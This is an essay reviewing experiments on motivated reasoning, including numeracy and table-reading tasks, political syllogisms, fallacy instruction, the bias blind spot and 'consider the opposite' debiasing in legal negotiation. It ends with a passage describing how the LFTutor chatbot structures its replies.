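If numerate people go wrong because they stop too early, it might help to make them look at the figures another way. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) tested this by having participants consider competing statistical interpretations of the data before answering. Highly numerate participants were then more likely than less numerate ones to choose the correct interpretation when it contradicted their beliefs. Ballarini and Sloman conclude that numerate people were biased when producing their own answers but not when evaluating reasons for answers.

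The experiment had only 55 participants, which limits support for its appealing suggestion that people can judge an unwelcome interpretation fairly once someone has shown it to them. Ballarini and Sloman also reported failing to replicate Kahan's effect. A guest post on the website of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project (2017) questioned whether such a study could count as a convincing replication, and the same doubt applies to the study's more hopeful finding.

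Connor and colleagues tried a looser form of encouragement, which they called active reasoning. Before seeing the table, participants spent about ten minutes researching medical treatments or immigration policy. Some used rbutr, a website that pairs articles with rebuttals, while the rest searched the internet freely. The two groups were about equally accurate. Every participant did research, so the experiment can't show whether either method was better than none, and some people complained that rbutr was broken or hard to use. Accuracy was also close to the 41% in Kahan's experiment, where people did no research. General reading about an issue doesn't show people that they need to calculate proportions from the table, such as 223 out of 298.

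Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave participants help with the calculation itself. In their first experiment, 974 people in the UK saw either the skin cream problem or one about whether support for Islamic extremism rose or fell in German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. The main analysis compared the 323 people with the highest and lowest scores on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers deference to authority, conservatism and traditionalism.

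On the prayer room problem, low scorers were right 71% of the time when extremism had fallen and 52% when it had risen. High scorers were right 31% of the time when it had fallen and 54% when it had risen, although that difference fell just short of significance. Numeracy did not affect how far people leaned towards their own side, but highly numerate people were right less often on the political problem (68%) than on the skin cream problem (89%).

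All the participants then saw the same problem again with a written explanation that worked through the percentages. Accuracy rose from 53% to 63%, but the bias shrank only slightly. Gustafsson and colleagues suspected that many people had not read the explanation. In a second experiment, with 1,004 people, they put the percentages in the table itself, and the bias fell substantially.

Neither experiment had a group that saw the problem twice without help, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. But practice alone would not explain why the percentages reduced the bias so much more than the explanation did. People may have been willing to accept an unwelcome answer when it was obvious, but not to make the effort to work it out.

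Other attempts to simplify the problem have been less successful. Gustafsson and colleagues report that when Baker and colleagues used easier numbers, accuracy improved but most of the bias remained. Yu and Opfer drew the figures as shaded lines of equal length, so people could compare proportions by eye. Accuracy was 56% with the lines and 43% with the table, but people still did better when the answer matched their prior attitudes, and numeracy still increased this tendency. A clearer presentation can therefore make people on both sides more accurate without making them less biased.

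### Cognitive reflection

Numeracy and cognitive reflection tests overlap, and Kahan's numeracy test included reflection questions. But people also have to decide what to believe when there is nothing to calculate. *Mind over bias* (2025) describes a preregistered study in which 504 people in the UK made 4,963 ratings of news messages. Participants favoured messages that suited their motives, on both political and non-political topics. The researchers compared this bias with participants' cognitive reflection and inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an automatic response.

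Both relationships were probably small. On political topics, more reflective people were, if anything, less biased, contrary to what Kahan's account predicts. The results for inhibitory control were inconclusive.

However, the kind of news may matter. In research that pooled earlier data and added experiments in the United States and Greece, more reflective people were more prone to political bias, but only when they judged hard news (news about policy). This may be because hard news gives them more to argue with.

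### Which finding has held up

Researchers disagree about how often the original result has been replicated. Connor and colleagues count four earlier projects as successes, including one by Kahan and Peters with 1,596 participants and one about climate change with 504 Australians. Stagnaro and colleagues count the Australian study as the only independent success, alongside six failures and three mixed results, one of which is Persson's replication.

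Part of the confusion comes from the term "motivated numeracy". Connor and colleagues say they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect, but they reproduced only the partisan bias. They did not find that the bias was larger among numerate people, which was the surprising part of Kahan's result and the one that would worry a teacher.

The partisan bias has replicated well. It appeared in Stagnaro's random sample of Americans, Connor's European sample and Gustafsson's British one, with different political issues each time. Ballarini and Sloman also found it, though they could not reproduce the effect of numeracy.

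The evidence that skilled people are more biased is much weaker. They may be more biased on some issues and not on others. Yu and Opfer cite research in which numerate people were less biased about refugees and crime but more biased about gender quotas and company profits. They call for a meta-analysis, which would combine many studies' results, to test whether the effect depends on how closely people's politics match their beliefs about the issue. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, likewise list studies in which numeracy increased the bias, reduced it or made no clear difference. Given these mixed results, Stagnaro's study is the best single guide for the United States, because it used a large random sample and several topics. It suggests that numeracy makes people more accurate but does not much change their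 bias.

This does not show that skill is equally harmless when people evaluate arguments. Anyone who divides 223 by 298 correctly gets the same answer, whatever they hope to find, so a numerate person can protect a belief only by not doing the calculation. No calculation settles whether an argument about gun control is sound, so a skilled reader who wants to reject it can keep looking for an assumption to dispute. Taber and Lodge found their sophistication effect with arguments, so replications of a table-reading experiment cannot settle whether they were right.

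## Lessons in logic and fallacies, tested on political arguments

Judging a syllogism, like reading one of Kahan's tables, has a correct answer. A syllogism is a short argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, whatever the topic. Researchers can therefore write valid and invalid syllogisms for both sides of a political issue and see whether people judge them by the same standard. Some have also compared people who had studied logic with people who had not, and one team gave its participants a short lesson first.

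### Political syllogisms

Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, gave 16 political syllogisms to 924 visitors to a psychology website. One went roughly like this: all dangerous drugs should be illegal; marijuana is a dangerous drug; so marijuana should be illegal. Someone who wants to legalise marijuana may dispute both premises, but the conclusion follows from them. The researchers told participants to assume that the premises were true and judge only whether the conclusion followed. Half the syllogisms were valid, and half had conclusions that liberals tend to believe.

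Participants got 73% right. The more conservative they were, the more often they called arguments with conservative conclusions valid and the less often they accepted arguments with liberal ones. This happened whether or not the arguments were valid, so people on each side were too lenient with their own side's arguments and too strict with the other side's.

Joe's earlier experience gave him a reason to doubt the school breakfast study. The participants here had no such reason to judge an argument invalid when they disbelieved its conclusion, because a false conclusion can follow logically from false premises. They showed belief bias, though we can't tell from the results whether they wanted the conclusions to be true or simply believed them.

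In the second study, 1,489 people took a lesson before the test. The lesson reviewed basic logic and gave them four easy arguments to practise on, with the correct answer after each. They then evaluated four political arguments in more conversational language. One was about a judge who believes that people may end the life of any living thing that is not a person, and that a fetus is a person. She concludes that nobody may end the life of a fetus. Her conclusion doesn't follow, because her rule covers only things that are not persons. Similarly, a rule that all shops except bakeries may open on Sundays doesn't settle whether bakeries may open, since another rule might allow it.

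In the third study, a nationally representative sample of American liberals and conservatives judged four non-political arguments and then the same political arguments as in the second study.

| Study | Participants | Political arguments each | Correct answers | Effect of politics on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 924 | 16 | 73% | 2.20 (1.99 to 2.43) |
| Second, after the lesson | 1,489 | 4 | 53% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.45) |
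| Third | 1,109 | 4 | 56% | 1.17 (1.04 to 1.33) |

The last column gives the odds ratio for the interaction between the participant's ideology, the argument's ideology and the argument's validity, with the range of plausible values in brackets. A value of 1 would mean people were equally accurate whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. All three values are above 1, so all three groups were biased.

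The figure fell from 2.20 to 1.26, but the lesson may not have reduced the bias. The second study also had different participants and harder arguments, and its participants did little better than chance. Someone who guesses every answer at random will be right about half the time on both sides, so harder arguments can lower this figure even if nobody becomes fairer.

Gampa and colleagues correctly write that participants failed to overcome their bias even after training, but everyone in the second study took the lesson, so there is no way to tell whether it reduced their bias, increased it or had no effect. The third study is the closest to an untrained comparison, because it used the same political arguments and Gampa and colleagues do not report giving feedback on the practice arguments. Bias was slightly lower in that study, but the ranges overlap and the two groups of participants came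 from different places. Four easy exercises are also a weak test of what a whole course in logic might do.

### People who had already studied logic

*My Point Is Valid, Yours Is Not* (Čavojová, Šrol and Adamus, 2018) reports a more worrying result. The researchers asked 387 people in Slovakia and Poland, mostly university students, for their views on abortion. Participants then judged 36 syllogisms, some neutral and others with a pro-life or pro-choice conclusion.

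Jarrett (2018), in *"My-side bias" makes it difficult for us to see the logic*, reports that participants had trouble accepting valid arguments against their own views and rejecting invalid arguments that supported them. The effect was modest and seemed stronger among people with more pro-life attitudes. It was larger among people with previous experience or training in logic, though the researchers were not sure why.

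Jarrett suggests that training may have made people more confident in accepting arguments for their own views. A student who did well in a logic course might trust her first impression instead of working through the argument. That would explain the result, but it is a guess.

Self-selection could also explain it. As Skeptophilia's *The danger of myside bias* (2018) notes, participants reported their experience of logic in a questionnaire, so the researchers did not decide who had it. Suppose that pro-life participants are 20 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer suits them, that pro-choice participants are 10 points more accurate when it suits them, and that training changes neither gap. If 60% of the trained participants are pro-life but only 30% of the untrained ones are, the average gap will be 16 points among the trained and 13 among the untrained, so the trained group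 will look more biased.

Beginners might also look fair because they are not really doing the task. Someone who calls every syllogism valid will make plenty of mistakes but treat both sides alike. Such people are common enough to matter. Keller, Hazelaar and colleagues excluded 59 of 498 participants from one experiment in *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023) for giving the same answer every time. If a logic course gets people to start telling valid arguments from invalid ones, it could expose a bias they previously had no way to show, much as the café owner's training did.

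The result may not generalise, either. In *Ideología y razonamiento* (2020), a Spanish-language study of 247 people, participants evaluated arguments about legalising abortion and lowering the age of criminal responsibility. Those with more training in logic showed less myside bias. The two studies point in opposite directions, and neither can separate the effect of training from existing differences between people who get more of it and people who get less. There is therefore little reason to think that studying logic makes people either more biased or fairer.

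### Analytical thinking and payment

If skill with arguments made bias worse, analytical people should be especially biased when judging political syllogisms. Aspernäs, Erlandsson and Nilsson tested this with a representative sample of 1,005 people in Sweden, as PsyPost reported in *New research demonstrates that political ideology can taint logical reasoning* (2022). Participants did better when the correct answer suited their politics, particularly on divisive issues such as asylum for refugees and climate change.

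Analytical left-wing participants were more accurate than other left-wing participants on every kind of syllogism. Analytical right-wing participants were more accurate than others on the right on non-political syllogisms and on those where the correct answer suited the left, but not on those where it suited the right. On political syllogisms, they therefore did better only when the correct answer was unwelcome, whereas Kahan's numerate participants had most of their advantage when it was welcome. Aspernäs and colleagues conclude that analytical thinking may reduce the bias. The evidence is thin, though, because Keller and colleagues describe part of this pattern as only a hint of an interaction, and the pattern did not appear on the left.

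*Ideological belief bias with political syllogisms* (Calvillo and colleagues, 2020), an American study, found that people who scored higher on cognitive reflection were better at syllogisms but neither more nor less biased than others.

Keller and colleagues tried paying people for correct answers. They asked 439 Americans about their politics and, in a separate session, gave them 24 syllogisms, half of them political. Each syllogism linked its terms through a made-up word, as in "all abortions are mibs". A random half of the participants could earn 10 cents for each correct answer, enough to almost double their $2.50 fee, and the rest were offered no bonus.

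The table shows how often participants at the two political extremes were right. Each group had only about 40 people, so the percentages are approximate.

| Argument | Very liberal participants | Very conservative participants |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, liberal conclusion | 87% | 74% |
| Valid, conservative conclusion | 74% | 91% |
| Invalid, liberal conclusion | 40% | 59% |
| Invalid, conservative conclusion | 52% | 40% |

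Both groups did better when the correct answer suited them, and the bonus made no detectable difference to this. The bonus also did not clearly improve accuracy. People who could earn it got 16.3 answers right on average, compared with 15.8 for the others (*p* = 0.125).

The bonus makes it less likely that participants knew the right answers but gave wrong ones out of loyalty, although 10 cents may be too little to outweigh loyalty. More likely, they did not know how to check a syllogism. Paying people for correct answers gives them what Kunda calls an accuracy goal, but it doesn't teach them how to reach it. Gampa's lesson taught a little of the method without a bonus, and neither team combined the two.

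### The dispute over teaching fallacies

People rarely argue about politics in syllogisms. Critical thinking courses also teach informal fallacies, in which the fault lies in an argument's content rather than its structure. In a slippery slope argument, for example, someone predicts a chain of bad consequences without good evidence that each would lead to the next. Deciding how much evidence is enough leaves more room for preference than checking a syllogism does. Massolo and Traversi gave 138 people both formal and informal arguments and found significantly more myside bias with the informal ones.

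The philosopher Maarten Boudry used to teach fallacies and now thinks that teaching them is harmful. In *The Fallacy Fallacy*, an essay for the magazine Persuasion, he recalls asking students to find fallacies in newspaper articles and political debates. The students began to see fallacies everywhere. They thought labeling an argument was enough, and most of their labels were wrong. When Boudry tried the exercise himself, he found hardly any clear examples, and he dropped it after a few years.

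In 2015, Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci offered an explanation they call the Fallacy Fork. If a teacher defines a fallacy strictly, almost nobody commits it. Hardly anyone believes, for instance, that whatever happens before an event must have caused it. A looser definition covers plenty of arguments, but many of them are reasonable. Boudry imagines eating mushrooms he picked in the forest, feeling sick half an hour later and blaming the mushrooms, which is sensible reasoning that a textbook might call a fallacy.

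If an amateur forager feels sick after eating mushrooms she picked, the strength of the argument that they caused it depends on the facts. Suppose one in ten such meals makes her sick. If she otherwise feels sick on only one evening in a hundred, the mushrooms are about ten times as likely to be the cause as anything else. If she has stomach trouble every other evening, something else is about five times as likely to be the cause as the mushrooms. The argument has the same form in both cases, so a student who has learned to recognise the form still has to decide whether a particular argument is bad.

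Motivated reasoning can affect that decision. Boudry complains that fallacy theory supplies "high-minded excuses to dismiss any argument you don't like". In the high-street example, readers never rejected a sound argument. Suppose instead that the café owner comes out of her course like one of Boudry's students. She still catches four of the five flawed arguments on the opposing side and one of the five on her own, but she also dismisses three of the opposing side's sound ones. She accepts nine arguments for her side and three against it, so her odds are 2^6 to 1, or 64 to 1 (about 98%). She is now far more one-sided than before the course, but she still sorts only 12 of the 20 arguments correctly, the same number as before.

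But Boudry's evidence is his own recollection of teaching. He had told his students to find fallacies, which would tempt anyone to report a few doubtful ones. He also doesn't say whether they found more fallacies in articles they disagreed with, so his story is better evidence of careless labelling than of bias.

Stephen Downes, who has also taught and written about fallacies, largely agrees with Boudry's diagnosis but never stopped teaching them. He teaches students to look for signs of a fallacy, reconstruct the reasoning to confirm that the fallacy is there, and then show why the reasoning fails. He says anyone who names the fallacy in their reply is doing it wrong. This method should prevent many false alarms, because a student can't explain what is wrong with the mushroom argument by saying "post hoc". But it also takes more work, which students may do only for arguments they dislike.

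In *The Fallacy Guide*, Ariel also defends teaching fallacies. She doubts that they are as rare as critics claim, and suggests that the lack of convincing textbook examples, which Boudry and his co-authors pointed to, may reflect how textbooks are written. She gives more weight to the complaints that fallacy lessons ignore context and make students adversarial. In her course at Tel Aviv University, students analyse opinion pieces in small groups, comment on one another's work and contribute real examples to an online guide.

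Classmates can challenge a careless label, but they may not when they all share the same politics. Massolo and Traversi (2025), in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, asked 111 Argentine psychology students to judge syllogisms about abortion, first alone, then in groups, then alone again. About 92% of the students supported abortion rights. Working alone, they accepted 66% of the valid arguments whose conclusions they liked and 65% of those whose conclusions they disliked. In groups, they accepted 92% and 75%, so the gap grew from 1 percentage point to 17. It was 8 points when they worked alone again.

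Discussion was associated with better judgments of valid arguments on both sides, but the improvement was larger for arguments whose conclusions students welcomed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since students judged the same arguments three times. Students may also have become more willing to accept welcome conclusions, which would raise their scores on valid arguments for those conclusions even if their logic hadn't improved.

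### A trial of fallacy lessons

In *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news*, Hruschka and Appel (2023) tested a lesson on fallacies against a comparison group, which Boudry's class lacked. They randomly assigned 116 German undergraduates to study one of two texts for about half an hour. One explained five fallacies, including the straw man (misrepresenting an opponent's argument to make it easier to attack) and false cause. The other explained what fake news is and how to recognise it.

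Seven to ten days later, all the students took a test that asked whether arguments were fallacious and, if so, why. Those who had studied fallacies scored 1.07 standard deviations higher than the others. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in that group did better than about 86% of the other group. People can learn to recognise fallacies quickly and remember them for at least a week.

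But the test would not have detected Boudry's problem. It awarded a point for each fallacy a student spotted, and the three sound arguments were unscored fillers. A student who called every argument fallacious would have got full marks for spotting fallacies, although the marks for explaining the faults would have been harder to earn.

Students also rated the accuracy of six real and six fake news stories. The two groups were about equally good at telling them apart (*p* = 0.489). Students who were better at fallacies were also better at this, but they may have been more careful readers. Those who had studied fallacies rated both real and fake stories as slightly more accurate. This counts slightly against the idea that fallacy lessons make people suspicious of everything, but the other students had just learned about fake news, and there was no untrained group to compare them with.

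A third of the stories suited the left, a third suited the right and the rest were neutral. Hruschka and Appel could have used this split to look for bias, but they did not report the results by readers' politics. If left-wing students became better at rejecting right-wing fakes and worse at rejecting left-wing ones, their overall score could stay the same. Readers' views do affect such judgments. In *Educating for Democracy in a Partisan Age*, Kahne and Bowyer (2017) showed simulated online posts about controversial issues to 2,101 people aged 15 to 27. Participants' judgments of a post's accuracy depended more on whether it agreed with their views than on whether it contained a false statement.

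### Who commits the fallacy

In *Fallacies and biases*, Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024) looked at both sides separately, though without any training. They showed 20 left-wing participants 30 short political exchanges. In 20 of the exchanges, the second speaker attacked a straw man. For example, one speaker called for more help for refugees fleeing war, and the other replied that the country couldn't let in just anyone without background checks. The researchers asked participants to ignore their own opinions and rate the quality of each argument from 1 to 10, then interviewed them about their ratings.

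| Reply | Average rating for left-wing replies | Average rating for right-wing replies |
|---|---|---|
| No straw man | 7.09 | 3.12 |
| Straw man | 6.01 | 2.50 |

Participants rated a left-wing reply that misrepresented its opponent nearly twice as high as a right-wing reply that didn't. Overall, they rated left-wing replies 3.66 points higher than right-wing ones, while a straw man lowered a reply's rating by only 0.85 points. In the interviews, they mentioned the misrepresentation less than half the time, and they were not significantly more likely to miss a straw man when it came from their own side.

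This looks like bias in rating arguments but not in detecting fallacies. With only 20 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a large difference in detection. The gap in ratings is also hard to interpret because every participant was left-wing. Without conservatives for comparison, we can't tell whether the right-wing replies were simply worse.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, avoided that difficulty by changing only who had supposedly written an argument. After a brief introduction to fallacies, 505 Americans rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories on a scale of 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy. Participants were randomly told that the author was a human, an AI, a human with AI help or an AI with human help, or were told nothing about the author. In reality, people had written all the comments with AI help.

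Sound comments got similar ratings whatever the label. Fallacious comments averaged 3.35 when labeled as written by a human and 3.37 when labeled as written by a human with AI help, but 2.53 when labeled as written by an AI, 2.59 for an AI with human help, and 2.40 with no label. Participants who believed a human was the main author also finished about three minutes sooner. They may have read less critically because they trusted the author.

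This is selective scrutiny, since people let the same fallacy pass more easily under one label than another. The results show that people who have just read about fallacies can still apply what they learned unevenly. The stories were deliberately uncontroversial, so the experiment can't show that people are equally lenient with their own political side. Using the reader's own party and the opposing one as labels would test for political bias in the same way.

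Nahar and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The labels had little effect on the models' ratings, but the models separated sound comments from fallacious ones less well than people who saw no label. Those people rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones, while the difference was 1.24 points for Gemini and only about 0.7 for each of the other two models.

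Apparently, no trial has randomly assigned people to learn about fallacies and then reported separately how well they judged arguments for and against their own side. Keller and colleagues also wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet tested a way to reduce ideological bias in syllogisms, although Gampa's participants had taken a lesson. We therefore still don't know whether fallacy training makes people less fair, or whether it would work better alongside a warning about bias.

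One possible exception is *Debiasing Politically Motivated Reasoning with Value-Adaptive Instruction* (Diana, Stamper and colleagues, 2022), which adapts its teaching to the learner's values. It builds on their earlier paper, *Predicting Bias in the Evaluation of Unlabeled Political Arguments*, which introduced an automatic way to measure how closely the values in a text match its reader's. The closer the match, the stronger people thought the argument was. A tutor could use this measure to give feedback when a learner is most likely to judge an argument leniently.

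## Warnings about bias compared with arguing against oneself

Yudkowsky advised teachers to warn students about biased reasoning before teaching them much else about bias. A warning that people look for flaws mainly in arguments they dislike can help a student only if she suspects that she does this too, but most people think they are less biased than average.

### The bias blind spot

Psychologists measure the bias blind spot by describing a bias, then asking people how strongly they show it themselves and how strongly the average person does. The blind spot is the gap between the two ratings. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) did this with common errors such as outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports that West and colleagues found larger blind spots among people who scored higher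 on cognitive reflection and open-minded thinking and who reported better college entrance scores.

West and colleagues wrote that more able people show less of most biases, although the journalist Lehrer reported in the New Yorker that clever people are more biased in general. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out this discrepancy. Myside bias is an exception, because Stanovich and colleagues report that it has very little relation to intelligence. An intelligent student is therefore about as likely as anyone else to favour her own side, and probably no more likely to notice.

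Mandel and colleagues ran two online experiments, with 653 and 404 Canadians and Americans, who took an ability test instead of reporting old scores. In the first, participants rated their own bias at an average of 4.20 on a seven-point scale and the average respondent's at 4.73. The gap appeared for all fourteen biases, including a tendency to be harder on evidence that one's own habits are dangerous. People who scored higher on the ability test again had larger blind spots, but the correlation was only 0.20 in both experiments, so ability accounted for about 4% of the variation in blind spot size.

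The second experiment tested whether people who say they are less biased than others are right, using tasks that reveal six biases, including belief bias. Participants who thought themselves less prone to belief bias than others were not detectably less prone, although more able participants did show less of it. Of the six biases, only the halo effect, such as assuming that an attractive person is also nice, was weaker in people with a larger blind spot for it. Each person did only one version of each task, so the experiment could have missed weak relationships.

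West's finding suggests that students who learn to reason better will not automatically get better at noticing their own bias. Mandel's finding suggests that asking students how biased they are is a poor way to find out.

Mandel and colleagues also doubt that the blind spot is mainly a failure of self-knowledge. Participants read descriptions of biases that people in general show, so those who then rate the average person as highly biased may only be repeating what they read, which included nothing about them in particular. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated others above the midpoint of the scale, while 50% rated themselves above it. In earlier research by Pronin and colleagues, people rated their own parents as about as unbiased as themselves, which also suggests that people don't give low bias ratings only to themselves.

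If this explanation is right, a lesson could shrink students' blind spots by persuading them to give themselves worse ratings, without changing how they treat an argument. Researchers have designed a video game to reduce the blind spot. They would have to measure how people handle evidence to know whether such training makes anyone fairer.

### Negotiators who knew about the bias

Bargaining experiments provide such a measure. In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), as in the team's earlier studies, one participant plays a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision and another plays the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and background, then predict how much a judge awarded after reading them. They have half an hour to settle, while legal fees mount. If they fail, the driver owes what the judge awarded.

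A plaintiff who expects the judge to award $41,000 will turn down an offer of $30,000, even though a defendant who expects $19,000 would think it generous. In the earlier experiments, plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. The experimenters assigned these roles at random and gave both sides identical information, so at least one side's predictions must have been wrong on average. Amina and Joe, by contrast, could honestly disagree about school breakfasts because they had seen different schools.

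Participants who learned their side only after reading the case showed no such bias, and more of them settled. Little and Nunnari's participants also reasoned less one-sidedly when they learned their side after reading. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude in their review of this research, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively.

The team had also tried telling negotiators about the bias, but this changed neither the size of the bias nor the number of pairs who settled. Like Yudkowsky's acquaintance, the negotiators who had been told applied the lesson to the other person. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune.

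Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience would teach people any better. A litigant would have to go to trial many times, and get much less than she expected each time, before she suspected her own judgement, and even then she could blame the judges.

### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

In the 1997 experiment, 98 business students negotiated in 49 pairs. In 23 pairs, both students read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their case and are then surprised by the ruling. Both also had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The other 26 pairs negotiated without this exercise. The results counted towards the students' grades, and students also earned money or marks for predicting the award accurately.

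| | No exercise | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between plaintiff's and defendant's predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Without the exercise, the gap between the two sides' predictions was more than two-thirds of the judge's $30,560 award. After the exercise, defendants were about as likely as plaintiffs to predict the higher award. The sample was small, so the true gap after the exercise could plausibly be zero, but it could also be more than $15,000.

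The exercise also contained a warning. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that the students first read that plaintiffs' answers in earlier experiments were typically $20,000 higher than defendants', a passage the 1997 article omits. Since a warning had no effect by itself, the list probably made the difference. But this conclusion relies on comparing separate experiments, and the list may have worked only because the warning came first.

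Another problem is that plaintiffs were told in the instructions that awards are often lower than they expect, while defendants were told that awards are often higher. A plaintiff could have lowered her prediction because of that information alone, without finding any weakness in her case.

### Being fair and considering the opposite

Babcock and colleagues chose their exercise because similar ones had worked against other biases. For example, people became less overconfident when they listed arguments against their own predictions. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which a number that someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it. They found that experts, too, were less affected when they listed arguments against the number.

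*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested the approach on social issues, where people take sides, as they rarely do over an anchor. It compared telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible with telling them to consider the opposite. Under the second instruction, a supporter of the death penalty who reads that murders fell after a state introduced it could ask whether she would trust the same research if murders had risen.

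Lord and colleagues found that telling people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair, both when people judged new evidence on a social issue and when they tested their impressions of someone's personality. Materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious also reduced bias, even without the instruction. People apparently don't need to recognise their bias for the method to work, as long as something makes them think about the alternative.

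*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) tested a reminder to be neutral. In a classroom exercise, 391 law students worked on a real insider-trading case in groups of three, acting as the government's lawyer, the defendant's lawyer and the judge. They then predicted which side the Supreme Court would favour. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who had argued against it. Most had first seen their side of the case less than an hour earlier.

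In the last two of the six semesters, a random half of the students first read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as a "neutral, sober observer". The reminder had no detectable effect. Only some of the 391 students took part in this test, so it could have missed a small benefit.

Paying people to be accurate doesn't seem to help either. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment by Engel and Glöckner in which people playing prosecutors and defence lawyers could earn 100 euros for accurately predicting a ruling. They remained biased, so it seems less likely that the similar result in Keller's syllogism experiment was due to its bonus being only 10 cents.

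### Repeating the exercise with law students

Stark and Milyavsky gave the motorcycle case to 468 students at twelve American law schools, who played the two sides' lawyers. They raised all the sums by half to allow for inflation and cut a sentence they thought too suggestive. They asked each student to predict the judge's award and to name a settlement they would consider fair. The table shows how much higher the answers were from students playing the plaintiff's lawyer than from those playing the defendant's.

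| | No exercise | Listed own side's weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted award | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| Fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

After the exercise, the two sides no longer differed reliably in their predictions, but they disagreed about fairness almost as much as before. The gap in predictions was only marginally significant to begin with (*p* = 0.07), so the exercise had less to correct there. But its effects on the two questions did differ significantly (*p* = 0.021).

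Stark and Milyavsky suggest that the exercise helps with objective judgements, such as predicting what a neutral judge will do, but not with subjective ones. The hint in the instructions could produce the same pattern. Students could learn from it which way their predictions were likely to be wrong, but it gave them no reason to change their minds about what was fair. Still, the students took the exercise seriously. Most listed more than one weakness, and their points were generally sensible, such as that the plaintiff had not seen a doctor until months after the crash.

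They also measured need for closure, a preference for a definite answer over ambiguity. Students who scored high on it were more biased, but the exercise seemed to help them as much as the others, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. If the result holds up, teachers don't need to reserve the exercise for students who are already open-minded.

These students had no attachment to the motorcyclist or the driver before the experiment, and their bias may not have been motivated. Spamann notes that such bias can persist after people give up their role and no longer have a reason to favour their assigned side. One explanation is that people build a coherent story around the side they are given and then find it hard to see the case any other way.

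People may be harder to help when they have a personal stake in the case. Stark and Milyavsky report that other researchers tried to reduce practising lawyers' overconfidence about their actual cases but could not reproduce the benefit. Those researchers suspected that the lawyers were more resistant because they were more invested in the outcome. Lord's experiment is more encouraging because it dealt with social issues that people already had opinions about. But it is four decades old, and judging new evidence fairly is easier than giving up a case one has worked on for months.

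### Who chooses the target

A warning about bias is about people in general, so those who hear it have to decide whom it applies to. The negotiators applied it to their opponents. An instruction to list the weaknesses in one's own case can only be applied to oneself.

Spamann's reminder complicates this explanation. It was about the students' own role, so they could hardly have thought it was about someone else, but they stayed biased. The reminder didn't give them a task, and by then they may have had mostly one side's arguments in mind. In the first experiment with the motorcycle case, participants remembered more arguments for their own side than for the other. Someone in that position can sincerely try to be neutral and still weigh a lopsided set of reasons, whereas listing the weaknesses of their own side makes them find the missing ones.

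After her course, the café owner had caught four flaws in the opposing side's arguments but only one in her own side's, which left her with odds of 8 to 1. If she hears that people go easy on their own side, she may think of the taxi driver and stay at 8 to 1. If she has to look for flaws in her own side's arguments and finds three more, she will accept six arguments on each side and return to even odds.

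This works because she had already gone through the opposing arguments. Before the course, she accepted nine arguments on each side. If she had then found three more flaws only in her own side's arguments, she would have ended at 8 to 1 against her own side. Arguing against oneself is also selective scrutiny, and it makes people fairer only if they already favored their own side by about the same amount. Stark and Milyavsky think some of their students may have been underconfident about their cases from the start. Listing further weaknesses could make those students even more underconfident.

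Neither experiment on the exercise included a group that listed weaknesses in the opponent's case. Such a group would do the same kind of work for the same length of time, differing only in whose case it criticized. If that difference matters, these participants should end up at least as biased as those who did no exercise.

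## LFTutor, a chatbot that teaches people to spot fallacies

LFTutor, a chatbot that Shi and colleagues built at ETH Zurich, picks a political statement that contains a fallacy and argues about it with a learner who thinks it is sound. Like the negotiators who listed the weaknesses in their own case, the learner doesn't get to choose whose argument to criticise.

### How LFTutor chooses a reply

LFTutor breaks down arguments using a method from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. An argument has a claim, grounds (the evidence for the claim) and a warrant, the often unstated assumption that connects the two. Suppose someone says that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend of his was involved in scandals. The claim is that the candidate is unfit, the grounds are the friend's scandals, and the warrant is that a friend's scandals reflect on the candidate. The scandals may be real, so a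 good tutor would question the warrant.

Each time the learner replies, LFTutor goes through four steps. First, it compares the reply with a stored list of points it and the learner have already disagreed on. If the learner has made a new claim, LFTutor adds it to the list. If the learner has only repeated an old claim with an old example, LFTutor asks for a new one and skips the next two steps.

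Otherwise, it works out what the learner is asking for or what their argument lacks, then chooses one of four responses. The table shows each response to a statement that the US healthcare system is weak because it covers too few children.

| Learner's reply | LFTutor's response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asks what is wrong with the statement | Explains the flaw | Says that funding and infrastructure also affect the system |
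| Gives no evidence | Asks for evidence | Asks for a case in which coverage alone decided how stable a system was |
| Doesn't say why the evidence supports the claim | Questions the assumption | Asks why the learner thinks coverage is the only major problem |
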